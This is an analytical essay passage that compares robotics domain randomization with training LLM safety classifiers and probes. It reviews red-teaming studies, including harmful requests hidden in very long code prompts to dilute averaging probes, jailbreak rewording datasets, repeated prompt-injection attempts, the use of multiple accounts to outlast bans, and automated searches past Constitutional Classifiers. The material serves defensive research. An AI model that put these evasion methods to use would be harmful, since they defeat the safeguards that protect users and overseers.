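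Suppose that there are four equally common kinds and that the test consists of tool calls. The three statistics work as follows:

- R compares half-gain sizes. If a probe needs 10 examples when all are tool calls and 40 when they come from the full mixture, R is 4. The 40 mixed examples include about 10 tool calls, so the other 30 contributed nothing. If the other kinds were just as useful, R would be 1.
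- G is the share of the improvement that remains without the tested kind. If the full mixture raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.90, and the mixture without tool calls raises it to 0.60, G is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.
- T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others in the same dataset. It is 0.5 if nothing transfers and 1 if everything does.

Checkervarty calculated all three for generated examples, and again for examples from the same sources as the test data, which the table calls real. The values are medians, each calculated separately:

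| Concept and data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, all kinds | R | G | T |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply, generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful reply, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction, generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

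A single kind is about equally easy to learn under all three concepts, taking 7 to 17 examples. The concepts differ in how much training on one kind improves performance on the others. A probe for high-stakes situations keeps 95% of its improvement when trained without examples of the tested kind. For instruction following, R is close to 6, the value it would have if training on any of the six kinds didn't help with the others. A reply that wrongly refuses a question has little in common with one that contradicts a document, although both fail to follow the instruction. Checkervarty calculates that this lack of transfer explains 79% of the difference between how much data instruction following needs and how much the other two concepts need on generated examples, and 66% on real ones.

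A developer with no access to real traffic can still calculate T, since it needs only generated examples. Checkervarty turns it into a rough budget with the formula

estimated R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

where K is the number of kinds. For instruction following, T = 0.80 and K = 6 give an estimate of 3.0, but the measured median across test distributions was 6.3. With real examples the estimate was much better, at 5.1 against 4.7. In all three concepts, T was higher for generated examples than for real ones. Generated kinds therefore seem to resemble each other more than real kinds do, and a developer who has only synthetic text is likely to overestimate how far one kind covers another.

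Naming a kind of example in the prompt does not guarantee good examples of it. High-stakes probes trained on 590 examples from the detailed prompt reached an average AUROC of at least 0.96 on three of their test distributions but only 0.82 on tool calls. For probes trained on real examples of the tested kind, the fitted curves levelled off at 0.99 or above on every distribution. More synthetic examples would probably not close that gap, since the high-stakes curves had already flattened.

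The clearest failure was on one of the tests for harmful replies, which contrasts ordinary chatbot conversations with the most harmful attempts from an earlier red-teaming project. Probes trained on synthetic text reached only 0.74 on this test, against 0.93 or more on the other three. For the two generators with usable results, removing the synthetic examples written for this kind of data made the improvement about 3.6 times as large. Real examples of this kind were valuable, and a mixed set of real data needed 6.8 times as many examples to match a set of this kind alone. The generators probably wrote text that fitted the description but did not resemble the real conversations.

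### Long prompts and short training data

A production system gives a more extreme example of a missing kind. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for cyberattack requests almost entirely on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1,928 attacks and 1,206 harmless messages, plus 41 multi-turn conversations. To create long attacks for testing, they inserted harmful requests into prompts filled with computer code, using a method that could produce prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed:

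| Classifier | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Automated red teaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
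| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +5, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a 200-token prompt the average is (500 − 100) / 200 = 2, so the probe catches the attack. In a 10,000-token prompt the average is (500 − 9,900) / 10,000 = −0.94, so the probe misses it. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but 900,000 tokens of code can still outweigh a short request.

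Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues got almost the same result without long training examples by changing the probe. The design they selected calculates a weighted average for each ten-token window and uses the highest average. In the example above, a window inside the harmful request scores 5 no matter how much code surrounds it.

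Like the Minitaur controllers with four inputs, this probe improves coverage by ignoring a difference between training and deployment. Once the probe has reduced a prompt to its most suspicious ten tokens, a long attack looks much like a short one. The risk is that a long harmless prompt contains many more windows that could score highly by chance. One related design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, but the selected probe flagged 1.2%.

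The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, although the training data included them. The 41 multi-turn conversations made up only 1.3% of that data, which may be part of the reason, as the C / w limit would suggest. These attacks are also inherently hard to detect because they become harmful gradually. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not rely on this training set, missed 13.5% of them.

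Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable probe design and diverse training data. They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending a prompt to Gemini only when the probe was uncertain. The combination sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini and had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

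### Can style supply a missing kind?

The attention probe's original training data included neither jailbreaks nor long prompts. The probe missed only 2.4% of short attacks disguised with known jailbreak techniques, such as adding a string of characters, but it missed 87.9% of long attacks. It coped with many new surface forms but failed on a new kind of input. However, known jailbreaks may be easy to spot because the added text itself looks suspicious. When a language model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 43.4%.

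Checkervarty's two prompts come closer to testing what a developer would do. For instruction following, the general prompt asked for "NEW and DIVERSE" examples with widely varied types of instruction, but it did not describe the test distributions. The detailed prompt named six kinds of failure and allowed longer, multi-turn conversations. With 590 examples from each, the average AUROC was 0.71 for the general prompt and 0.84 for the detailed one. For one generator, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 general examples to 0.71 with 590. For harmful replies, naming the kinds added at most 0.03.

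Neither project varied style alone. A direct test would remove one kind of content from the training set, rewrite the remaining examples in many styles, and measure accuracy on the missing kind. Until someone runs this test, the evidence suggests that style variation cannot replace a missing kind of content. Probes did well on a missing kind when they could learn the same concept from the other kinds, as with high-stakes situations, or when their design made the difference irrelevant, as with the ten-token windows. Neither success depended on more variation in tone or wording.

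A developer can therefore leave some kinds out safely, but has to find out which ones. T helps only with kinds that someone has listed. If users have started sending a kind of conversation that nobody put in the prompt, T may be close to 1 for every listed kind while the classifier fails on the new one, and only real traffic will reveal the failure.

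## Widening the randomization or measuring the target

Real data is useful before training as well as for exposing failures after deployment. Roboticists often use it to measure the real system and set the simulator's parameters to match, a practice called system identification. Time on a physical robot is scarce, so they must decide how much to measure and how much uncertainty to leave to randomization. A developer who can obtain a few dozen real conversations or attacks faces a similar decision.

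### Ten real trials or a wider range

Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied this trade-off on a simulated pendulum in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* A second simulator with hidden settings stood in for the real pendulum, which made it practical to train and test 250 policies in their main experiment. The hidden pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the developer's initial guess was 1.0 for both.

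They varied the amount of measurement and the width of the randomization independently. To measure, they ran 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 rollouts (trial runs) on the hidden pendulum with random pushes, then searched for the mass and length that best predicted its noisy speed readings. In each training episode, the simulator drew a mass and a length from a range around the estimate. The widest range extended 50% either way, so an estimate of 1.0 gave values from 0.5 to 1.5. At the narrowest setting, the simulator always used the estimate itself. Rizvi and Tomar trained ten policies for each of the 25 combinations, and also trained some without measurement on the full range of plausible values. The return is a sum of penalties, so values closer to zero are better:

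| Real rollouts | Values used in training | Average return |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | Within 50% of the guess | −764 |
| 0 | Everything from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |

Ten rollouts brought nearly all the benefit of fifty. Training on the range from 0.3 to 3.0, which contains the true values, was no better than training on the wrong guess, within the margin of error. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a policy trained to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. Once they had some real data, widening the range by 20% either way reduced performance by 18 to 35 points, and widening it by 50% reduced performance by 165 to 198.

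The measurements did not have to be precise. After 50 rollouts, the estimate was still 0.64 away from the true mass and length, partly because sensor noise biased the fit. The initial guess was 1.12 away.

Rizvi and Tomar stress that they chose an easy case for measurement. Only two parameters were unknown, the rollouts revealed both, and the right settings would have made the simulator match the target exactly. They expect randomization to be more useful when there is a structural mismatch, which their setup did not have. Policies trained on the wide ranges may also have needed more than the 75,000 training steps each received.

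About five rollouts were enough when the noise was half as strong, and about fifty when it was twice as strong. Widening the range helped somewhat as a substitute for measurement, but only when the developer had no real data and the initial guess was far off, as it was for a hidden pendulum with a mass of 2.5 and a length of 2.0.

### Why wide ranges make policies cautious

Training for the best average return favours behaviour that works acceptably in every simulated world. Suppose a robot has to open drawers and cannot tell in advance how stiff they are. A slow pull earns 6 points on any drawer. A quick pull earns 10 points if the stiffness is close to normal, but otherwise the gripper slips and the robot earns nothing. If 90% of the simulated drawers are close to normal, the quick pull averages 9 points and the robot learns to use it. If the developer widens the range until only 40% are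 close to normal, the quick pull averages 4 points and the robot learns the slow pull. It then earns 4 points fewer on every near-normal drawer than it would with a quick pull.

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, saw similar caution in a simulated robot arm. When they varied a cabinet's sideways position with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the arm learned to open the drawer. With more variation, up to 10 cm, it learned to reach the handle but not to open the drawer. The cause may differ from that in the example above, since this robot could observe the handle's position. All the policies trained for the same number of iterations, so the more varied task may have been too hard to learn in that time.

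A wide range can also include impossible tasks. In another experiment, Chebotar and colleagues trained a robot to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. When they randomized the sizes of the peg, hole and rope over a wide range, many versions had a peg too big for the hole or a rope too short to reach it.

He and Xu discuss methods that train on the worst simulated cases instead of the average, and conclude that the resulting conservatism helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences. Otherwise, it lowers performance unnecessarily.

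*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper by engineers at the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin. They write that heavy randomization has "fallen out of practice" in humanoid robotics in favour of more rigorous system identification and state estimation. They did not survey other teams, so the paper is better evidence of what experienced developers believe than of how common each method is.

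Morgenstein and colleagues also describe drawbacks of measurement. Parameters fitted in one simulator may not work in another, so a team can become tied to the simulator it has tuned. A faithful model of a heavy robot can also make learning harder. They therefore train a first policy for their humanoid in a simplified simulator, then train a second policy to imitate its movements in the accurate one.

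### Letting real data set the ranges

Developers still choose most randomization ranges by trial and error, according to He and Xu. Several methods use real data to choose them instead, combining measurement with randomization.

SimOpt, a method from Chebotar and colleagues, starts with a modest range of simulator settings and trains a policy on it. It then runs the policy three times on the real robot and thousands of times in simulation under different settings. SimOpt shifts the range towards the settings that best reproduce the real movements, and repeats the process. Each shift has to be small, because the policy has learned to act only under settings in the old range.

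In the peg task, the real robot missed the hole at first. After two rounds of SimOpt, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. Another robot opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round. The researchers did not test these robots with policies trained on wide fixed ranges, but they made a related comparison in simulation. In five rounds, SimOpt adapted to a cabinet 22 cm from its original position. A fixed range would have needed a standard deviation of at least 10 cm to cover that distance, and with that much variation the robot never learned to open the drawer.

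Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, do not try to match the robot's movements at all. Their method, BayRn, looks for the ranges that produce the best policy on the real robot. If φ stands for the means and variances of the randomized settings, it solves two nested problems:

π(φ) = the policy with the highest average return in simulations drawn from φ

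φ* = the φ for which π(φ) earns the highest return on the real robot

Testing each φ means training a new policy and running it on the robot, so BayRn cannot try many. It fits a statistical model that predicts the real return for each φ and uses the predictions to choose the next φ to test. The only real data it needs is the return from each run.

Muratore and colleagues compared methods on two real machines, one that had to swing up and balance a pendulum and one that had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. They trained 20 policies per method for each task and ran each policy five times. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the real machines. On the pendulum, the median policy succeeded with SimOpt, BayRn and fixed ranges, but results varied much more with fixed ranges. The team had drawn the fixed settings at random from plausible values,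 so some of that variation probably reflects lucky and unlucky ranges.

This result is compatible with Rizvi and Tomar's, even though fixed ranges worked here without any measurement, because Muratore and colleagues started from the machines' data sheets, which were already a good guide. BayRn's final averages for the pendulum were within 10% of the data-sheet values, whereas Rizvi and Tomar's initial guess was half the true mass. The pendulum was also a physical machine, so the simulation had errors that changing a few masses and lengths could not remove. Moderate variation around a good estimate can make up for some of those errors.

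Both adaptive methods can go wrong. SimOpt sometimes chose extreme settings, which produced a useless policy. That policy's movements then provided poor data for choosing the next settings, and the results got steadily worse. BayRn uses only the policy's score, and a low score can mean either that the policy transferred badly or that it never learned the task in simulation.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI adjusted the randomization ranges according to the policy's performance. Its method, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single simulated environment based on values measured on the robot. It regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range grows if the policy performs well enough and shrinks if it performs badly.

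The team tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop or a time-out. The averages come from 500 simulated trials and ten real trials of each policy:

| Training | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
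| Automatic ranges, largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Wider ranges coincided with better transfer here. The reported range sizes imply that the automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set ones for the same training time (geometric mean per parameter), and at least 2.1 times as wide in the largest run. The largest run also had much more training, so the second row is the fairer comparison with the hand-set ranges.

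Two features may explain why wide randomization did not make these policies overly cautious. The ranges widened only as fast as the policy learned to handle them, and the policy had a memory, which the OpenAI team thinks let it identify its environment and adjust. In effect, it measured the target while it was running. A classifier that judges each message alone cannot do this, so its developer has to supply information about the target beforehand, through the training data.

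Ranges tuned by hand can also go out of date. An earlier OpenAI policy had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand but averaged only 4.0 when the team ran it again, presumably because they had since changed the hand and the rest of the setup.

### What a few real conversations add

McKenzie and colleagues measured how much real examples add to synthetic ones when training a probe for high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o wrote the situations behind their synthetic messages in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, across varied topics, types of user and types of harm. They instructed it to keep the two messages in a pair as similar as possible. The messages came in four tones, four languages (English, Hindi, German and French) and several formats, with target lengths of about 20 to 200 words.

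The final set had about 8,000 messages. The researchers had discarded ambiguous messages, which give the classifier no clear right answer to learn. Filtering out messages with revealing words did not fully stop the probe from relying on such words. It flagged a harmless question about leaving through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

To see how much style mattered, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one tone, language, length or format and tested them on the others. None of these differences had a significant effect on accuracy. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test data overall, but averaged about 0.92 across the six outside datasets. Most of that gap therefore probably came from something other than the styles they had varied.

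The team suggests some causes for the incomplete transfer. In some tool-use conversations, a routine request is high-stakes only because of where the system is deployed. Short social media posts often lack the context needed to judge them. More variation in tone would do little to fix either problem. However, the team did not train a probe on text without style variation and test it on the outside datasets, so nobody knows how much the variation contributed to the transfer they achieved.

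At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best language-model classifier detected 55% of high-stakes cases and the probe detected 43%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. Because the probe needs roughly a millionth of the computation, they propose using it as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

For each of four outside datasets, they then continued training the probe on a small sample of real data, half of it high-stakes. As few as 32 examples improved the average AUROC, and with larger samples the probe outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 examples from the target dataset, a probe first trained on synthetic text outperformed one trained on those examples alone, although the advantage shrank as the sample grew.

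McKenzie and colleagues did not compare 32 real examples with extra synthetic ones. But Checkervarty's curves for the same concept had already flattened, so more text from the same generators would probably have added little.

This test favours the small sample because the additional examples came from the same dataset as the test examples and so matched the target closely. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. Human reviewers agreed with its high or low labels about 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time, so the labels were at least reasonable.

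The datasets also differ from the traffic a deployed safety classifier receives, because they are balanced and most are not adversarial. A patient describing chest pain is in a high-stakes conversation but is not trying to get past a safeguard. Two datasets do contain attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot, and the probe reached AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 on them.

A sample of 32 is also much harder to collect when the positive examples are attacks. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a developer who samples traffic at random has to review about 160,000 messages to find 16 attacks.

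### Training data shaped by real attacks

Developers can avoid much of that search by starting where attacks are more common. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) began with two public collections of chatbot conversations. They took prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept the roughly 17,000 that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each prompt, about 105,000 in total, which fell into roughly 5,700 groups.

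The researchers had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven of these tactics, chosen at random, then filtered out rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer risky. They put harmless requests through a similar process. The resulting synthetic dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples.

Existing training data was also unrealistic compared with the user logs. Prompts from the logs contained 6.3 tactics on average, compared with about 1.9 in three public safety datasets. Some of this difference comes from keeping only log prompts that had worked on a model, which probably favoured elaborate ones.

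Jiang and colleagues trained chatbots on parts of the dataset, together with ordinary instructions. The table shows how often each chatbot gave in to harmful requests:

| Safety data in training | Plain requests | Attacks built from the mined tactics | Separate jailbreaks written by people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Plain examples only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial examples only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
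| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Training on 100,000 plain examples, half of them harmful, almost eliminated failures on plain requests but helped much less against attacks. The last column is the best test of transfer, since the attacks in the third column came from the same pipeline as the training data. A chatbot trained without the harmless examples refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 1.6% for one trained on everything.

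These were chatbots, not separate classifiers. The researchers also did not compare the mined tactics with an equally varied set generated by a language model, so the gain may come from the tactics' variety rather than their origin in real conversations.

In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues trained a classifier directly on real attacks. They work at 0DIN, a Mozilla project that pays security researchers to report attacks on commercial language models. Of the 68,935 training examples, 3,426 came from these reports. Nearly all the rest came from WildJailbreak and ordinary WildChat conversations, so the classifier also learned from many synthetic attacks.

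The team trained a second version without the reports and tested both on JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks. They also used WildGuardTest, whose prompts resemble those in WildJailbreak:

| Measure | With the reports | Without them |
|---|---:|---:|
| JailbreakBench: attacks missed | 12.1% | 77.5% |
| JailbreakBench: false alarms | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench: AUROC | 0.954 | 0.733 |
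| WildGuardTest: AUROC | 0.878 | 0.800 |

The miss rates exaggerate how much the reports helped. Both versions used the same threshold, and the one without the reports flagged far fewer messages of every kind, so it missed more attacks but also raised fewer false alarms. A fairer comparison would set each version's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell considerably without the reports, so they made the classifier better at telling attacks from harmless messages.

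The experiment has other limitations. The team trained each version only once and measured false-alarm rates on 100 harmless prompts. The reports are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, and 0DIN has an interest in showing that they are valuable. However, the comparison could also understate the reports' value. Both versions started from a model that 0DIN had already trained to spot duplicate reports, and if that training used the same reports, the second version had some exposure to them.

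The loss was concentrated in attacks that optimization programs had produced, which differ from the public training data. Without the reports, the classifier missed 85% to 96% of them. On attacks in fluent language, which the public data covered well, the miss rate rose only from 11.6% to 31.9%. The reports may therefore have helped mainly by adding kinds of content that the public data lacked.

Silverstein and colleagues argue that synthetic data cannot provide what the reports do, but they did not test this, which would have required replacing the 3,426 reports with the same number of synthetic attacks of the same kinds. The second version most often missed attacks from published programs, so a developer who knew to include such attacks could have generated similar ones. The developer might have needed only a handful of real reports to learn that this kind was missing.

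## Attackers who choose their own wording

A person whose message is refused can reword it and try again, so the attacks a classifier receives depend partly on its own weaknesses. Most problems in robotics lack this feedback. For example, a floor does not become more slippery because a robot walks badly on slippery floors.

Domain randomization minimizes the average loss:

average-case loss of f = average over x, y and e of ℓ( f(o(x, e)), y )

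As before, x is the request, e is its style, y is the correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Against someone who searches for a weakness, the more relevant quantity is

worst-case loss of f = average over x and y of [ maximum over e in E(x) of ℓ( f(o(x, e)), y ) ]

where E(x) is the set of wordings an attacker could use for request x. The maximum is appropriate only for harmful requests. People with harmless requests do not look for wordings that set off the alarm, so the average is still the right measure of false alarms.

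Which classifier is better can depend on which of the two objectives is used. Suppose classifier A misses one in a thousand wordings of every harmful request, while classifier B misses every wording of 1% of harmful requests and none of the rest. A has the lower average miss rate, 0.1% against 1%. But an attacker who could try every wording would get every request past A and only 1% of them past B.

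### The effect of repeated tries

Real attackers can try only some of the possible wordings. If a classifier misses a share p of random rewordings and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one miss in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier misses 5% of attacks, an attacker who makes fifty independent tries has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of getting at least one past it. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would need a miss rate of about 0.1%.

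Tries are rarely independent, however. Suppose the classifier misses half the rewordings of one request in ten and catches every rewording of the rest. The average miss rate is still 5%, but fifty tries succeed for only about 10% of requests. Any variation in the miss rate between requests lowers the 92% figure. An attacker who works out why earlier tries failed can do better than random rewording, which raises it.

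Repeated prompt injection attempts can be far from independent. In one test from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after about eight. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Newer models resist repeated attempts better. In another prompt injection test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder.

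Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If a provider closes an account after three flagged messages, an attacker with a 5% chance per try has a 14% chance of getting something through first (1 − 0.95³). Using 17 accounts raises that chance to about 93%, so bans help only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated search that got past Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, enough that a provider could notice and block them.

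Bans also affect innocent users. If a classifier flags 0.05% of a harmless user's messages, a user who sends 2,000 gets one flag on average. If the flags are independent, about 8% of such users would get three or more, so a provider would have to review cases before closing accounts.

Finally, getting past the classifier helps an attacker only if the model's answer is usable. If one in five of the classifier's misses produces a usable answer, the attacker's success rate per try falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of at least one success in fifty independent tries falls from 92% to about 40%.

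### Training on the worst simulated cases

Some roboticists have shifted from training for the average case towards training for the worst. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop while varying its torso mass, the ground friction, and the damping and inertia of its joints. In each round, they drew 240 versions of the simulator, ran the policy once in each, and updated it using only the runs with the lowest returns.

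ε is the share of runs the method keeps. With ε = 1, the method is ordinary domain randomization. With ε = 0.1, the policy learns from the worst 24 of the 240 runs. The method approximately maximizes the average return over the worst share ε of simulators, called the conditional value at risk. As ε approaches zero, this average becomes the return in the worst simulator.

The researchers tested the policies on a grid of simulator settings:

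| Training | Average return | Median return | 10th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 |
| Varied simulators, all runs | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 |
| Varied simulators, worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 |
| Varied simulators, worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 |

Training on the worst 10% of runs lowered the average return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. That is a small loss for much better results in difficult conditions. Training on the worst 5% lowered the average further, and the 10th percentile fell too.

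Learning was also unstable when the policy trained only on its worst runs from the start. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that this keeps a policy from exploring enough to find good behaviour, so they used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

The resulting policy tolerated some changes that were absent from training. When the team fixed the torso mass during training and varied the other settings, the policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied too. All these tests were in simulation. EPOpt can also select only from conditions the developer has decided to simulate, whereas an attacker can use wording the developer never thought of.

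### Training against a learned opponent

An opponent that learns can look for weaknesses more freely. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two policies together. The protagonist μ controls the robot, and the adversary ν pushes on parts of its body, such as its feet. If R is the protagonist's total reward, the aim is to find

maximum over μ of [ minimum over ν of R(μ, ν) ]

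Training alternates between the two policies, with one fixed while the other learns. He and Xu classify this method and EPOpt as domain randomization that optimizes the lower tail of the simulated cases instead of the mean.

In simulation, this caution hardly reduced performance. Without any disturbance, the best policies trained against an adversary scored 7% and 8% higher than ordinary ones on two walking and running tasks, and within about 1% of them on three others. They also coped better with changes in mass and friction, even though the adversary could only apply forces. But Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong forces make learning unstable, and in the extreme case the adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

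Later experiments suggest that chosen disturbances do much more damage than random ones. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), one simulated robot arm tried to pick up a block while another got in its way. A trained opponent reduced the success rate by an extra 30% compared with one that moved at random. Training against this opponent raised the first arm's success rate from about 30% to 50%. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a driving policy that had no collisions at first but got rapidly worse as an adversary trained against it.

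A learned opponent is not always the better choice, however. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, compared several methods on two simulated balancing tasks, with 20 training runs per method. Their own method rewards the opponent for the harm it does relative to the squared size of its pushes, so it has less reason to use extreme force. The table shows the average cost on the easier task, where lower is better:

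| Training | No disturbance | Strongest push | Worst change in mass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No variation | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Learned opponent | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Learned opponent with moderated force | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Training with random masses gave the best protection against changes in mass but the worst against pushes. On the harder task, balancing a two-part pendulum, the moderated opponent was clearly better at preparing the controller for pushes. With that training, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes under a fairly strong push, compared with 54% to 100% for five other methods. Random pushes helped on this task too, but less.

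A more cautious safety classifier raises more false alarms. An opponent in text can also be too strong in a way that has no physical equivalent, because if it may change the meaning as well as the wording, it can produce mislabelled examples, as careless paraphrasing does. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly warns that implausible combinations of settings in ordinary randomization can teach a policy to ignore the wrong things. Pinto and colleagues could cap their opponent's force, but a limit on changes in meaning is harder to set.

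### Defending a single topic in 2024

Even a very narrow defence could fail against a determined attacker in 2024. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop language models from helping a user make a bomb. Human judges counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave actionable details beyond what Wikipedia offers.

The team retrained GPT-3.5 on ordinary requests mixed with 3,725 existing attacks on many harmful subjects, teaching it to refuse the attacks. An automated program that generated similar attacks drew 338 suspicious answers from the original model but only one, a false positive, from the three retrained versions combined. The training gave only partial protection against an unfamiliar kind of request that the researchers had found by hand. These requests succeeded 10% to 60% of the time against the three retrained versions,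 compared with 100% against the original.

Wang and colleagues also built a classifier by prompting GPT-4o to reason through a checklist about each conversation. Members of the public found six successful attacks in more than 3,000 attempts. At that 0.2% success rate, about 350 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. The judges confirmed no successes among thousands of automated attempts, but one of 321 existing jailbreaks got through consistently. Wang and colleagues concluded that the problem was unsolved even in a narrow domain.

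### Constitutional Classifiers++

Defences improved considerably over the next year or so. The first Constitutional Classifiers appeared early in 2025, and Constitutional Classifiers++ followed in January 2026.

The first version classified the prompt and the reply separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found attacks in which neither looked harmful alone. They replaced this design with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply as the model writes it, together with the prompt. The new design was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

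They then reduced the computation required in two steps. In a two-stage system, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. In the final system, a linear probe on the guarded model's activations screens the traffic instead and passes on about 5.5%. The second stage averages the probe's score with a text classifier's score, giving them nearly equal weight.

Red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) could earn up to $35,000 for a strategy that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious breach when one strategy got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer:

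| System | Relative cost | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per million queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of them found a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

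The final system had the lowest breach rate, but that rate is based on a single breach. If its true rate were the same as the previous design's, 198,000 queries would still produce one breach or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight breaches in 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate, which is firmer evidence of progress. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test for the two-stage and final systems, replacing four of the questions and giving red-teamers the old ones, with their grading criteria, to practise on.

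The reduction in false alarms is smaller than it may look. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first version, but their own implementation of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the final system needs about a thirtieth as much as the previous design.

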